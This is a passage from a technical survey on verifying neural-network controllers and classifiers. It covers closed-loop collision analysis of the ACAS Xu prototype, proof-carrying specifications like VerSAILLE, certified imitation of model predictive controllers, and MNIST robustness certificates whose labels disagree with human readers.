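The networks satisfy Property 3, which concerns head-on encounters, but the property applies only when it is too late for their outputs to prevent a collision. Its conditions include speeds of at least 980 ft/s for the own aircraft and 960 ft/s for the intruder, so the two approach each other at more than 1,900 ft/s. If they are at the same altitude, they meet in less than a second, and in that time even a strong turn moves the own aircraft only about 20 feet sideways. Avoiding the collision therefore depends on the networks' outputs during the preceding minute.

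Proving a property of a single decision does not prove that the whole flight is safe. The system decides again every second, and each turn changes the next input and may change which network is in use. A series of turns that each look reasonable can bring an aircraft back into danger. Ruling this out requires analyzing the closed loop, which includes the networks and the motion of both aircraft.

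### Working backwards from a collision

Bak and Tran analyzed the closed loop under assumptions that favor the system:

- The sensors are perfect.
- The own aircraft keeps a constant speed and follows every advisory immediately and exactly.
- The intruder flies straight at a constant speed.

A real system has to cope with sensor noise, slow responses and intruders that turn, so one that fails even without these difficulties is unsafe. A proof that a system is safe without them would be less conclusive, because it would depend on a very simple model of flight.

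They count a collision whenever the aircraft are less than 500 feet apart horizontally with no vertical separation left, which is the definition of a near mid-air collision. Simulating forwards from every possible encounter would be hopeless, so they worked backwards from the collisions:

1. Round the state to a grid. Before each decision, software rounds the positions, speeds and heading to one representative point per grid cell, and only then runs the network. Every state in a cell therefore gets the same advisory, and a single run of the network settles the whole cell. The method involves no reasoning about ReLUs, so it works for any kind of network.

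2. Divide the collisions into small sets. Only relative positions matter, so the intruder can always be at the origin, flying east. With cells of 500 feet, 100 ft/s and 1.5 degrees, there are 4 cells for position, 11 for own speed, 12 for intruder speed and 240 for heading. There are also 5 possible previous advisories and 2 cases for vertical motion, which makes 1,267,200 partitions.

3. Go back one second. For a given advisory, one second of flight is a linear operation with an exact inverse. It is therefore possible to calculate exactly which states lead into the collision set under that advisory.

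4. Discard what the networks would not do. For every grid cell among these earlier states, run the networks and keep the cell only if the output is the advisory in question.

5. Repeat. If no states remain, that collision cannot happen in the rounded system. If the search reaches a state in which the aircraft are more than 60,760 feet apart, beyond the system's range, it has found a complete path from ordinary flight to a collision.

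Such a path shows only that the rounded system is unsafe, so Bak and Tran simulated the flight again from the same starting point, using the original networks and no rounding. If the aircraft still collided, the counterexample was real; otherwise, they made the grid finer and searched again. They proved that this procedure eventually either proves the rounded system safe or finds a real collision in the original system.

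### The collisions

The search usually took less than a minute to find a collision that also happened with the original networks. In one such collision, the own aircraft flies at 140 ft/s and the intruder at 1,113 ft/s. The system orders a turn as soon as the intruder comes within range, but the own aircraft is too slow to get out of the way. Bak and Tran suggest that a longer range might fix this.

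In another, more troubling case, the intruder approaches from behind at 1,100 ft/s, while the own aircraft flies at 114 ft/s on a course that takes it clear of the intruder's path. The starting positions and speeds imply that the two would have passed about 4,300 feet apart if both had flown straight. But when the intruder is still more than 54,000 feet away, the system orders a weak right turn and keeps it up for most of a minute. This brings the own aircraft back into the intruder's path, and the two end up 254 feet apart.

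Designers usually evaluate a collision-avoidance system by simulating many encounters with and without it and comparing how many near collisions occur. Bak and Tran point out that a system can do well on this measure and still cause some collisions that would not have happened without it.

Both intruders flew faster than 600 knots (about 1,013 ft/s), which Christensen and colleagues report is the ground speed limit in the standards for the full systems. The prototype's training data included speeds up to 1,200 ft/s, however, so the encounters lie inside its intended operating range. Bak and Tran also found a collision with an intruder at 390 ft/s and an own aircraft at 111 ft/s, so the evidence that the prototype is unsafe doesn't come only from the faster encounters.

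That collision happens after more than two and a half minutes of flight. Shortly before it, the advisory switches from a weak left turn to a strong right turn, just as the intruder is directly behind the own aircraft and the angle to it jumps from −180 to 180 degrees. The two angles describe the same direction but are at opposite ends of the network's input range. Bak and Tran think this jump probably caused the collision. Christensen and colleagues suspect that the same kind of jump causes errors in similar networks, and propose using the sine and cosine of each angle as inputs, since neither jumps.

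Most of the collisions involved a slow own aircraft and a fast intruder, so Bak and Tran tried limiting the own aircraft to higher speeds. Using a finer grid, they proved the rounded system safe for own speeds of 1,000 to 1,200 ft/s. The proof covered 3.7 million cases and took about 32 minutes. The rounded system was unsafe for own speeds of 950 to 1,000 ft/s, and with a still finer grid they found a collision in the original system at 964.1 ft/s. In that flight, the aircraft started at different altitudes, with 75 seconds left before they lost their vertical separation. When that time ran out, they were 498.5 feet apart horizontally, inside the 500-foot limit.

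The speeds that Bak and Tran proved safe are almost all above the 600-knot limit in the standards. Their result shows that the method can produce proofs, but it covers hardly any flights the standards allow.

### What 150 million simulations found

An earlier evaluation of the prototype used 1.5 million simulated encounters. To see what that many simulations would reveal under their own assumptions, Bak and Tran ran 100 batches of 1.5 million for each of two cases, drawing starting states evenly from the whole operating range.

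When both aircraft flew at the same altitude, a batch contained 17.07 unsafe paths on average, or about one in 88,000 runs. When the vertical separation changed during the encounter, the average was 0.07, or about seven unsafe paths in 150 million runs, so at least 93 of the 100 batches contained none. By the 3/n rule, a batch with no unsafe paths supports the correct conclusion that fewer than about two in a million such encounters end in a collision, but it doesn't show which ones.

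The backward search also found level-flight collisions at speeds where simulation had found none. One involved an intruder at 390 ft/s, and another involved an own aircraft at 882 ft/s. In the level-flight collisions that simulation found, every intruder flew at 928 ft/s or faster, with an average of 998 ft/s, and every own aircraft flew at 452 ft/s or slower, with an average of 133 ft/s. An engineer relying on simulation alone might have wrongly concluded that the system was safe against slower intruders.

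### What the proof of safety covers

The proof of safety covers only the rounded system, although the counterexamples are collisions of the original one. The original networks receive the exact state, and near the edge of a grid cell they may output a different advisory from the one at the representative point. A single different turn can change the rest of the flight, so the original system has no guarantee even for own speeds of 1,000 to 1,200 ft/s.

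An operator could close this gap by flying the system with the rounding step installed, and Bak and Tran suggest that this might make certification easier. The rounded system behaves like a large lookup table. It would probably perform slightly worse, but it takes much less computation to analyze. An earlier study needed 227 CPU hours to prove that a simpler prototype with smaller networks and fixed speeds was safe. With the same fixed speeds, Bak and Tran proved the rounded version of the larger networks safe in about a minute on a server with 128 virtual processors.

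Another limitation is that Bak and Tran check for collisions only once a second. Two aircraft that approach head-on at 2,000 ft/s cross the 1,000-foot danger zone in half a second, so they could pass through it between checks. This weakens the proof but doesn't affect the counterexamples. Bak and Tran note that known methods could extend the analysis to continuous time.

Christensen and colleagues also work with a grid, but they want the software to match the lookup table at every grid point. They study HCAS and VCAS, open-source systems for horizontal and vertical avoidance that resemble early versions of ACAS X. Their "Safety Net" combines a network with a small table of corrections. They train the network on every grid point, then test it on the same points and store the correct advisory wherever the network is wrong. For VCAS, they test nine networks on about 4 million points each. In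 flight, the software checks the small table first and uses the network only if it finds no entry. The best networks are right on at least 97% of points, and the combined system is more than ten times smaller than the original table for VCAS and almost a thousand times smaller for HCAS.

The result is exact at the grid points but guarantees nothing between them. If the software also rounded every input to a grid point, as in Bak and Tran's system, the check would cover every input the network receives. It would still show only that the software matches the table, not that the table keeps aircraft apart. Teuber, Mitsch and Platzer (2024) point out in *Provably Safe Neural Network Controllers via Differential Dynamic Logic* that earlier researchers had shown the original ACAS X proposal was unsafe.

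### Deriving the specification from a rule already proved safe

VerSAILLE, a method by Teuber and colleagues, makes a property of single decisions imply safe flight by deriving the network's specification from a control rule already proved safe.

They explain it with a car that follows another car driving at a constant speed. If the car behind can brake at 5 m/s² and the gap is 40 meters, it can avoid a collision at any closing speed up to 20 m/s, because braking from 20 m/s takes exactly 40 meters. A state is recoverable if it leaves enough room to brake. The controller may choose any acceleration for the next 0.1 seconds as long as the state stays recoverable, and must otherwise brake fully. At a closing speed of 19 m/s, the car may coast, because coasting leaves a gap of 38.1 meters and braking would then take 36.1. At 19.8 m/s, it may not coast, because that would leave 38.0 meters and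 braking would take 39.2.

A controller that follows this rule never causes a collision, however long the trip. Every permitted action keeps a recoverable state recoverable, so if the state is recoverable now, it will be recoverable after every later decision. A theorem prover can check this argument using differential dynamic logic, a formal language for systems that combine software with continuous motion. The proof also covers the time between decisions, which Bak and Tran's analysis leaves out.

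The rule leaves the controller considerable freedom, which a neural network can use to save fuel or give a smoother ride. In every recoverable state, VerSAILLE requires the network to output an action that the rule permits. This requirement concerns a single decision, so a verifier can check it without simulating any motion. But unlike Reluplex's ten properties, it implies safety for unlimited time.

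Such specifications contain squares and products, like the braking distance, but most verifiers accept only linear conditions. Teuber and colleagues therefore built a second tool, Mosaic, which divides the input set into regions, replaces each curve with straight-line bounds, and passes the resulting linear problems to an existing verifier. Because the bounds are approximate, some of the counterexamples may be false, so Mosaic checks each one against the exact condition. This is feasible because the network is a single linear formula in a region around any counterexample, so the exact check involves only the few inputs and not hundreds of neurons. For one of the aircraft networks, the specification allows up to 39 trillion combinations of conditions, which Mosaic reduced to about 19,000 queries.

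### Two safe scenarios and six unsafe ones

Teuber and colleagues took a published rule for vertical avoidance that had already been proved safe and applied it to the VCAS networks, which output advisories to climb or descend. VCAS has a separate network for each previous advisory. The results do not cover the 45 ACAS Xu networks, which output only turn advisories. The analysis assumed an intruder in level flight and covered the networks' whole range of inputs for that case.

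| Previous advisory | Result | Hours for the full analysis | Regions with counterexamples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Do not climb | safe | 0.35 | none |
| Do not descend | safe | 0.28 | none |
| Descend at 1,500 ft/min or more | unsafe | 5.45 | 49,428 |
| Climb at 1,500 ft/min or more | unsafe | 5.18 | 34,658 |
| Strengthen descent to 1,500 ft/min or more | unsafe | 4.05 | 5,360 |
| Strengthen climb to 1,500 ft/min or more | unsafe | 4.89 | 11,323 |
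| Strengthen descent to 2,500 ft/min or more | unsafe | 3.66 | 5,259 |
| Strengthen climb to 2,500 ft/min or more | unsafe | 4.45 | 7,846 |

In one counterexample, the previous advisory was to climb at 1,500 ft/min or more. The network then advises a descent at the same rate or faster, and six seconds later the aircraft are in a near mid-air collision. Finding the first counterexample for each unsafe network took between about two minutes and an hour and a half. The rest of the time went into listing every region that contains a counterexample, so that engineers know where to retrain the network or install a backup.

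The two "safe" results are limited. The analysis, like the earlier work on the rule, leaves out "clear of conflict" advisories, so a network that gave only this advisory would pass. For intruders that climb or descend, Teuber and colleagues found counterexamples even for these two networks. The argument for unlimited time also requires every decision to follow the rule. Each advisory determines which network is used next, so a safe network gives little protection if its advisory leads to one of the six unsafe ones.

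The method had more success with cruise control. Teuber and colleagues trained a network with four layers of 64 ReLUs to follow another car and found that about 3% of its inputs led to unsafe actions, some of which caused crashes. They then retrained it twice, starting more of the practice runs in the regions where Mosaic had found counterexamples. A proof that took 124 seconds showed that the new network was safe for trips of any length, except when the gap was almost zero, where an emergency brake could take over. They also tried four tools that simulate the closed loop forwards for a limited time, but only one proved anything, which was safety for 0.1 seconds from 0.009% of the starting states.

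## Networks that replace a model predictive controller: guarantees that depend on a model of the plant

VerSAILLE starts from a rule with a proof of safety and lets the network choose any action the rule permits. Another way to reuse a proof is to train the network to copy a controller that already has one. If the copy is close enough and the original controller tolerates small errors in its commands, the proof carries over to the network. Several research groups have applied this idea to model predictive control.

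### Why engineers copy the controller

A model predictive controller (MPC) plans using equations that describe the plant. At each time step it searches for the sequence of commands that minimizes an objective function over the next N predicted steps, subject to limits on the commands and the plant's state. It applies only the first command, measures the new state, and plans again.

A model predictive controller (MPC) can take too long to plan. *Learning-based Approximate Model Predictive Control for an Impact Wrench Tool* (Benazet, Ricca and colleagues, 2025) describes a controller for a battery-powered wrench whose hammer strikes up to 40 times a second. The motor needs a new command every millisecond, but the exact MPC took 116 ms on average, even on a desktop processor. A network trained on 1.5 million solved examples took 0.24 ms.

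For linear plants with simple constraints, engineers can compute the whole control law in advance as a piecewise linear function. But the number of pieces can grow exponentially with the number of constraints, while a network of a given size always takes the same time to run.

### The argument in one dimension

Suppose the state of a plant is a single number x, which should stay near 0, and that it changes according to

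x⁺ = 1.2x + u + w.

Here x⁺ is the state one step later, u is the command, and w is a disturbance, such as a gust of wind, whose size never exceeds 0.1. Without control, x grows by 20% per step. The intended controller, u = −x, stands in for an MPC and turns the equation into x⁺ = 0.2x + w.

A network imitates this controller, and a verifier has proved that its output differs from −x by at most 0.06 for every x between −0.2 and 0.2. If the state is in that interval now, the size of the next state is at most

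0.2 × 0.2 + 0.06 + 0.1 = 0.2,

so the state never leaves the interval.

The imitation error enters the equation in the same way as the gust. A controller that can withstand disturbances of 0.16 can therefore withstand gusts of 0.1 and an imitation error of 0.06 together.

### The same argument for a chemical reactor

Alsmeier, Pfefferkorn and Findeisen (2026), in *Certified Neural Approximation of Robust Nonlinear Model Predictive Control*, extend this argument to nonlinear plants with several states:

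1. Choose the largest imitation error to allow, ε.

2. Convert it into a disturbance. If changing the command by one unit moves the next state by at most L, the imitation error acts like a disturbance of at most Lε.

3. Design an MPC that withstands this disturbance. It plans with stricter limits than the real ones, so the plant stays within the real limits even when disturbances push it off the plan. A known theorem then shows that the controller will always find a valid plan at the next step, and that the plant settles near its target.

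4. Train a network whose error is at most ε wherever the plant can go.

The last step is difficult because training only measures the error on examples. To cover the states in between, Alsmeier and colleagues use Lipschitz constants, which limit how fast a function's output can change with its input. Take any state and its nearest training example, at a distance of at most δ. Between the two, the MPC's command changes by at most L_MPC × δ and the network's by at most L_NN × δ. At the example itself, the two commands differ by at most some small amount ε_D. The error at the new state is therefore at most

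(L_MPC + L_NN) × δ + ε_D,

and placing the examples closely enough keeps this below ε.

Their main test is a simulated chemical reactor. Its state consists of four concentrations, and the command is the concentration of one ingredient in the feed, between 1 and 1.5 mol/L. They allowed an imitation error of 0.05, a tenth of that range. With Lipschitz constants of 3.15 and 3.5 and an ε_D of 0.01, every state had to be within 0.006 of an example. This took 6.4 million examples, each made by solving the MPC problem. At an average of 20.7 ms per solution, that is about 37 hours on a single processor thread.

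They then ran both controllers from 100 starting states for 160 steps each. Neither broke a limit, and the largest imitation error was 0.00086, about 58 times smaller than the bound. The network was 35 times faster than the MPC.

Tolerating errors restricts what the MPC can plan, as a second example shows more clearly. In this example, a drone moves only up and down, with a permitted thrust error of 3 newtons. The possible deviation from the plan accumulates over the 30 planned steps, so by the end the MPC has to leave about 19 meters of a 60-meter altitude range unused, along with about 19 m/s of a 50 m/s velocity range.

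The number of examples needed also grows exponentially with the number of states. The reactor's 6.4 million examples amount to about 50 per dimension. At that density, a plant with 12 states would need more than 10²⁰ examples.

### What is certain and what is only probable

The bound on the imitation error is deterministic. The error is at most ε at any state that has a close enough training example in the same region, within which the MPC's command varies smoothly.

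The guarantee for a whole run holds "almost surely", meaning with probability 1. The smoothness conditions can fail at states where a small change alters which limits constrain the plan. Alsmeier and colleagues assume that these states have zero volume, like a surface in a room, and that random noise with a continuous distribution acts on the plant. The chance of landing exactly on one of these states is then zero. An almost-sure guarantee is much stronger than a statistical one, which allows some rate of failure.

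However, some of the numbers in the reactor example come from samples. The network's Lipschitz constant is an upper bound computed from its weights, but the MPC's constant is an estimate from slopes measured at 10,000 points, and the control law could be steeper between them. The network fitted its examples better than necessary, so by the formula above, the MPC's true constant could be about 45% higher than the estimate before the bound of 0.05 failed.

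Alsmeier and colleagues also used a grid of 194,481 points to estimate the region in which the plant stays. They acknowledge that close spacing alone does not ensure that each state has an example in its own smooth region. A smooth region thinner than the spacing might contain no example. The theorem is proved, but for the reactor some of its conditions have only been tested, like the fixed neurons in the power-grid study.

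For linear plants, this gap is easier to close. *Imitation Learning of MPC with Neural Networks* (2025), which uses a similar error bound, notes that the Lipschitz constant of a linear MPC can be calculated. The trained network can also be verified directly. In *Hierarchical End-to-End Taylor Bounds for Complete Neural Network Verification* (2026), a network learns from an MPC that steers a six-state quadrotor around two spherical obstacles. Branch and bound then gives bounds on the states that the quadrotor can reach under the network's control. This check doesn't involve the MPC, so it doesn't require the MPC's Lipschitz constant.

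### When the plant differs from its model

Now suppose that the coefficient in the one-dimensional example is really 1.5, not 1.2. With u = −x, half of the old state remains after each step instead of a fifth. From x = 0.2, the next state can reach

0.5 × 0.2 + 0.06 + 0.1 = 0.26,

which is outside the interval. Every statement that the verifier proved about the network is still true, since the network still imitates −x to within 0.06 on the interval. But the state has now left that interval, so nothing limits the error of the next command. A more accurate verifier would not have helped, because the mistake is in the equation for the plant.

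A wider margin would have helped. If the verifier had proved the same error bound for all x between −0.5 and 0.5, the state would stay in that larger interval for any coefficient from 1 to 1.68, because 0.68 × 0.5 + 0.16 = 0.5. However, the verifier would have to check a larger set, and the guarantee about how close x stays to 0 would be weaker.

A model can be wrong even after careful work. For the impact wrench, Benazet and colleagues fitted the model's physical constants to measurements from the tool and added a statistical correction, also learned from the hardware. In simulation, the network kept the angle of the wrench's spring at each impact close to the target of 0.2 radians. On the real tool, the angle settled at about 0.16 radians, 20% below the target. Benazet and colleagues think the likely cause is a mismatch between the model and the hardware.

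The offset did no harm in this test, and the hammer stayed within its limit. But the older speed controller also kept the hammer within the limit, because the resistance was moderate. The network was also in control for only one second. The test shows that the model was inaccurate, but it gives little evidence of whether the network would keep the hammer within its limit under harder conditions.

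A proof can allow for model error if someone can bound it. *Learning Robust Control Lyapunov Functions through Lipschitz Neural Networks* (2026) includes wind in its model of a quadrotor, but assumes that the wind never accelerates it sideways at more than 0.003 m/s². That is about 0.03% of the acceleration due to gravity, so an ordinary breeze could exceed this limit.

Junnarkar, Arcak and Seiler (2024), in *Stability Margins of Neural Network Controllers*, instead train networks that stabilize a whole class of plants. They insert an unknown distortion between the controller and the plant, and limit its size with a number called the disk margin. For example, a symmetric disk margin of 2/3 covers every plant that responds between half as strongly and twice as strongly as the model predicts. After each training step, they try to certify that the network still has the required margin. If they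 can't, they move the weights to the nearest values they can certify. US aviation regulations already use related margins for conventional controllers. The method guarantees stability, but it doesn't guarantee that the plant respects limits such as a minimum altitude. Junnarkar and colleagues demonstrated it only in simulation, on a flexible rod mounted on a cart.

Researchers sometimes simplify the plant model to make it easier to verify. One benchmark in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* replaces the equations of a quadrotor with a small ReLU network trained to approximate them, so that verifiers don't have to handle sines and cosines. A proof then applies to the approximation. Extending it to the original equations would require a bound on the approximation's error, and extending it to a real quadrotor would also require a bound on how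 far the equations differ from the quadrotor's actual behavior.

### Certificates without a controller to copy

A network can also have its own certificate. The oldest type is a Lyapunov function, an energy-like quantity that is zero at the target state, positive everywhere else, and falls with every step, so the plant must approach the target. In the one-dimensional example without gusts or imitation error, x² is a Lyapunov function, because each step turns x into 0.2x and reduces x² by 96%. With the true coefficient of 1.5, x² still falls by 75% per step, and it would keep falling until the coefficient reached 2. The plant can therefore still converge under a modeling error that invalidates a tight bound on the state.

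For more complicated plants, researchers train a second network to serve as the Lyapunov function. Like a VerSAILLE specification, the condition covers only a single step, and a verifier checks it over a whole region. Shi, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Certified Training with Branch-and-Bound for Lyapunov-stable Neural Control*, compute the verifier's bounds during training and split the region wherever the bounds are too loose. The verifier later starts from these pieces. Verification took 49 seconds for a quadrotor with six states that moves in a vertical plane. A harder version, in which the controller must estimate the state from partial measurements, has eight inputs and took 0.8 hours and 2.7 billion subproblems. An earlier method had needed 8.9 hours to verify a region 164 times smaller. These guarantees all assume that the plant's equations are known.

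*Learning Certified Neural Network Controllers Using Contraction and Interval Analysis* (Harapanahalli, Coogan and Davydov, 2026) uses a different certificate, contraction, for a drone model with ten state variables. A system is contracting if any two of its trajectories move closer together over time. If one trajectory is the planned flight and the other is the actual flight, the drone converges to its plan. Contraction requires that a number computed from a 10-by-10 matrix never be positive. Interval arithmetic gives a range for each of the matrix's 100 entries over a whole piece of the region. Testing every combination of extreme values would mean checking more than 10³⁰ matrices, but a known theorem reduces this to 1,024.

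Training and certification together took 644 seconds on a desktop computer. The certified region includes tilts of up to 22.5 degrees, and within it a suitably weighted distance between two trajectories halves about every seven seconds. However, Harapanahalli and colleagues did not prove that the drone stays in the region, and did not limit the commands, although real motors have limits. Some of their 100 simulated flights left the region and later returned.

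A third approach follows the closed loop forwards and bounds all the states it can reach. *Closing the Loop* (Akinwande, Kochenderfer and Barrett, 2026) applies branch and bound to the network and the plant together, splitting both neurons and intermediate states. The method proved six of eight benchmark specifications that hold, taking from half a second to about 14 minutes for each. None of the six tools compared could handle the other two. One was a quadrotor with 12 states, but the other was a spacecraft docking problem with only four, so the number of states is not the only obstacle. The proofs also replace continuous motion with a simple step-by-step approximation, which changes the model of the plant.

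### When only sampling is possible

In *Two-Stage Learning of Stabilizing Neural Controllers via Zubov Sampling*, Li, Zhong and colleagues (2025) had weaker evidence for larger plants. They trained controllers and Lyapunov functions for continuous-time plants, which are harder to verify than step-by-step models. For plants with two or four states, they proved the Lyapunov condition throughout the region except in a small area around the target. For three plants with six states, they could only report that a strong gradient search had found no counterexample. They also proved that one of the three, a quadrotor, never leaves a certain set, and that proof took 58 hours.

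For a quadrotor with 12 states, longer searches often still found points where the Lyapunov condition fails, yet all of the more than one million sampled trajectories reached the target. Both results can hold because a controller can work even if its certificate is faulty. By the 3/n rule, the sample gives 95% confidence that fewer than about three in a million such flights fail to converge.

Benazet and colleagues also relied on samples. They simulated 35,000 trajectories and counted each one as a success if the network stayed within 2% of the MPC at every step. The network succeeded in 97.99% of them. Hoeffding's inequality, which bounds how far a sample average is likely to be from the true average, then gives a true success rate of at least 97.1% with 99% confidence. A trajectory that fails this test does not necessarily break a limit, but the argument that transfers the MPC's guarantees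 does not cover it without a bound on how large the error gets.

The number of trajectories needed can depend heavily on the statistical method. Using Hoeffding's inequality to show a success rate of 99.99% at the same confidence would take about 265 million trajectories, even if none failed. The exact calculation for tests without failures needs about 46,000.

Neither number depends on how many states the plant has, which is the main advantage of sampling. A statistical guarantee also needs no limit on the size of disturbances, whereas a worst-case proof needs a limit on each one, as well as equations for the plant. But a statistical guarantee holds only if the samples are independent and representative of actual use, and it allows rare failures that a proof would rule out.

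Sampling is the only option when a proof takes too much computation, as with the 12-state quadrotor, or when nobody can write down equations for the plant. The second case partly applies to the wrench, whose model leaves out the hammer's rebound because it varies unpredictably from one impact to the next.

Simulated samples still depend on the model, so the 97.1% figure applies to the simulated wrench. Sampling from the real tool would avoid this problem, and at 27 ms per impact, 35,000 impacts would take about 16 minutes. Successive impacts are not independent, so they would provide less evidence than 35,000 separate trials. Testing an aircraft this way would be more dangerous, because each failure could be a crash.

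## A certified digit classifier that disagrees with people: errors in the specification

A guarantee about an image classifier can rest on a wrong specification, even though it involves no physical system whose equations of motion could be wrong. In the standard example, a network that reads handwritten digits had a certificate with a correct proof, yet people disagreed with many of the answers the certificate covered.

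### Local robustness

The certificate was for local robustness, which *Scaling Neural Network Verification with Tensor Parallelism and Fully Sharded Data Parallelism* (2026) describes as the most widely studied property in the field. A grayscale image is a list of pixel values between 0 (black) and 1 (white). Take an image x₀ whose correct label is c. A network is locally robust at x₀ if it outputs c for every image x that satisfies

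|xᵢ − x₀ᵢ| ≤ ε for every pixel i.

The input set is therefore a cube centered on x₀, and ε determines its size. Other versions limit the number of pixels that change, or the total change. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) counts both the distance measure and ε as part of the specification, so someone has to choose them. *Neural Network Verification is a Programming Language Challenge* (Cordeiro, Daggitt and colleagues, 2025) uses the same name for a different condition, in which the network's scores may change by at most δ. If two scores are nearly tied, a change smaller than δ can still change the label, so a network can satisfy this condition and fail the one above.

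Let O(x) be the label that a person would give to image x. The network should output O(x) for every image, but a verifier can't check this because nobody has a formula for O. It can use the one known value, O(x₀) = c, and check local robustness, which means that the network outputs c throughout the cube. If no change of up to ε per pixel changes the label a person would give, then O(x) = c throughout the cube, and the network is locally robust exactly when it is right throughout the cube. But if some x in the cube looks like a different digit, the network can't be both locally robust and right about x.

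Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019), in *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*, explicitly state the assumption that small changes do not alter the true class. *Mathematical theory of deep learning* (2024) instead defines an adversarial example as an altered input that fools a classifier but that a person would put in the same class as the original. This definition rules out the conflict, but it brings back O, which a verifier can't evaluate.

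Carlini and colleagues also note that such proofs cover only a specific set of examples. For a new digit, a verifier can prove that the label stays the same for nearby images, but someone has to read the digit before the verifier can prove that the label is right.

### The certified network and the altered digits

Zhang and colleagues published the network in 2019. They used MNIST, a standard collection of 28 × 28 pixel images of handwritten digits. For 87% of the test images, they proved that the network gives the correct label as long as no pixel changes by more than 0.4.

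Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues (2020), in *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations*, looked for changes within that limit that would make people see a different digit. They used a program to make 100 altered images. For each test image, the program took training images of a different digit that is easily confused with the original. For example, it always paired a 1 with a 4 or a 7. It rotated, shifted, sheared and resized these training images to find a close match, then moved each of the original's pixels toward the match by at most 0.4. The program used no information about the networks under test. One of the researchers also altered 50 test images by hand, in an editor that enforced the same kind of limit.

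Forty people then each labeled 100 digits, half of which were unaltered. They all agreed on 98 of the 100 unaltered images, so the originals were rarely ambiguous. An alteration counted as successful if at least 70% of people gave the image the same new label. This happened for 37% of the automatic examples and 88% of the handmade ones.

The network gave the original label for 96% of the automatic examples. Its labels matched people's on only 60% of them according to the paper's introduction, or 63% according to the results section. On the handmade examples, its labels matched people's in 12% of cases.

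These figures follow almost entirely from the human answers. If people change their label on 37 of 100 images and the network changes almost none, the people and the network can agree on about 63. The certificate was never violated, and Tramèr and colleagues call the proof mathematically correct. The mistake was to read the certificate as a guarantee of 87% accuracy under changes of up to 0.4.

A classifier that always agreed with people would do badly on this measure. For 44 of the 50 handmade examples, a permitted change altered the digit that people saw, so this classifier would have to change its answer and violate the specification. It could be locally robust on only about 12% of test images, compared with 87% for the certified network.

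### How a network can be robust and wrong

At ε = 0.5, every pixel can reach 0.5, so every image can become uniformly gray, as Carlini and colleagues point out. The same gray image is therefore in the input set of every 3 and every 8. A network can give that image only one label, so it can't be robust at both a 3 and an 8.

At ε = 0.4 the specification becomes possible to satisfy. If a digit is drawn in white (1) on black (0), its strokes can fade to 0.6 at most, and new strokes can brighten to 0.4 at most. A program that turned every pixel above 0.5 white and every other pixel black would undo any such change. But a person can easily see a stroke of brightness 0.4 on a black background and reads it as part of the digit. *Exploiting Excessive Invariance Caused by Norm-Bounded Adversarial Robustness* (Jacobsen, Behrmann and colleagues, 2019) uses this kind of program as an example of a highly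 robust classifier, and shows two images that look like different digits to a person but become identical after this step.

They also describe an extreme case, a classifier that gives every image the same label. It is perfectly robust for any ε, and useless.

The certified network was much better than that, because it still read ordinary test digits well. Tramèr and colleagues explain how this is possible with a simplified task in which each input contains two important numbers. The first is 0.5 or −0.5, and its sign is the true label. The second is 1 or −1. Its sign is only weakly related to the label in general, but nearly always matches it in the tidied-up data used for training and testing. A classifier that uses only the second number is accurate on the test data and withstands any change of up to 0.99. But changing the first number by slightly more than 0.5 can reverse the true label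 without affecting the classifier's output. The number of bright pixels may play a similar role in MNIST, where it predicts the digit 8 fairly well, though it presumably doesn't in handwriting in general.

Ignoring changes that matter is called excessive invariance, and it also occurs in networks without any robustness training. Jacobsen, Behrmann and colleagues (2018), in *Excessive Invariance Causes Adversarial Vulnerability*, built a classifier that can run backwards. It turns an image into class scores plus many other numbers that don't affect the classification. They combined the scores of one photograph with the other numbers from a second photograph and ran the network in reverse. The resulting image looked like the second photograph but had exactly the same scores as the first for all 1,000 classes. They placed no limit on the size of the change, so this experiment doesn't test a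 certificate.

Tramèr and colleagues found that robustness training makes the problem worse. They tested several networks on the automatically generated images that had changed people's answers. With changes of up to 0.3, an ordinary network matched people's new answers on 33% of the images, while a network trained to resist changes of that size matched none. The percentages are rough because there were only about 20 images, but every robust network did worse than the ordinary one.

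### Why a better distance measure is hard to find

Pixel differences are a crude measure of how different two images look to people. Tramèr and colleagues show two altered copies of a goldfinch photograph, one with a pineapple in place of the bird and one with random noise added. Both copies are equally far from the original by the usual straight-line distance between lists of pixel values. A classifier should change its label for the pineapple but not for the noise, so no single limit on this distance gives the right specification.

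One possible fix is a better distance measure. Tramèr and colleagues call a measure aligned with human judgment if, for any image, every image of the same class is closer to it than every image of a different class. They prove that building such a measure is as hard as building a perfect classifier.

To prove this, suppose we have an aligned measure for digits. We can store ten images, one of each digit, and give any new image the label of the closest one. If the new image is a 7, the stored 7 must be closer than the other nine, so the label is always right. Conversely, a perfect classifier gives us an aligned measure if we set the distance between two images to 0 when they have the same label and to 1 when they don't.

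The lemma applies to a measure that works for every pair of images. A certificate requires only a region around each test image where the true label stays the same, and a small enough cube usually meets this condition. But the cube leaves out most other images of the same digit. For example, shifting a digit sideways by two pixels changes many pixels by almost 1, although a person still reads the same digit.

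### Smaller changes

An ε of 0.4 was too large for the experiment, and so was 0.3, which allowed changes that altered people's answers for 21% of the automatic examples and 26% of the handmade ones. Carlini and colleagues note that people can often read MNIST digits through noise of up to 0.3, but random noise is much less likely to add a new stroke than a change chosen to do so.

For color photographs, researchers use smaller values. *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment* (Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli, 2026) gives 8/255, or about 0.03, as the most common choice for CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes. Tramèr and colleagues cite studies in which changes of 25/255 reliably fooled people and changes of 32/255 could blend one class into another. Those changes are three to four times larger, so the true label probably survives almost any change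 of 8/255. The human trials in *Salient Information Preserving Adversarial Training Improves Clean and Robust Accuracy* (2025) suggest that people often notice changes of this size, but a person can notice that a picture of a cat has been altered and still see a cat.

A smaller ε therefore makes the specification correct, but the certificate also covers less. A network that is locally robust at every test photograph can still classify noise as a cat with high confidence. Salvatore and colleagues started with random noise and adjusted it until a network was more than 90% confident that it belonged to a given class. CIFAR-10 images consist of 3,072 numbers, and for an ordinary network the resulting images varied in about 3,060 independent directions, compared with about 10 for real photographs of the same class. The images varied in fewer directions for more robust networks, but even the most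 robust of the 18 networks tested confidently assigned a far wider range of images to a class than people would.

How much this matters depends on how the classifier is used. Cordeiro and colleagues argue against requiring any particular behavior for inputs that never occur in normal operation. This is reasonable for a camera that nobody tampers with, but an attacker can deliberately produce such inputs.

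Carlini and colleagues defend the small-change specification differently, arguing that a network that fails it will almost certainly fail under more realistic changes too. This makes it a useful minimum requirement when ε is small. At ε = 0.4, however, a network that behaved correctly would fail it for most digits.

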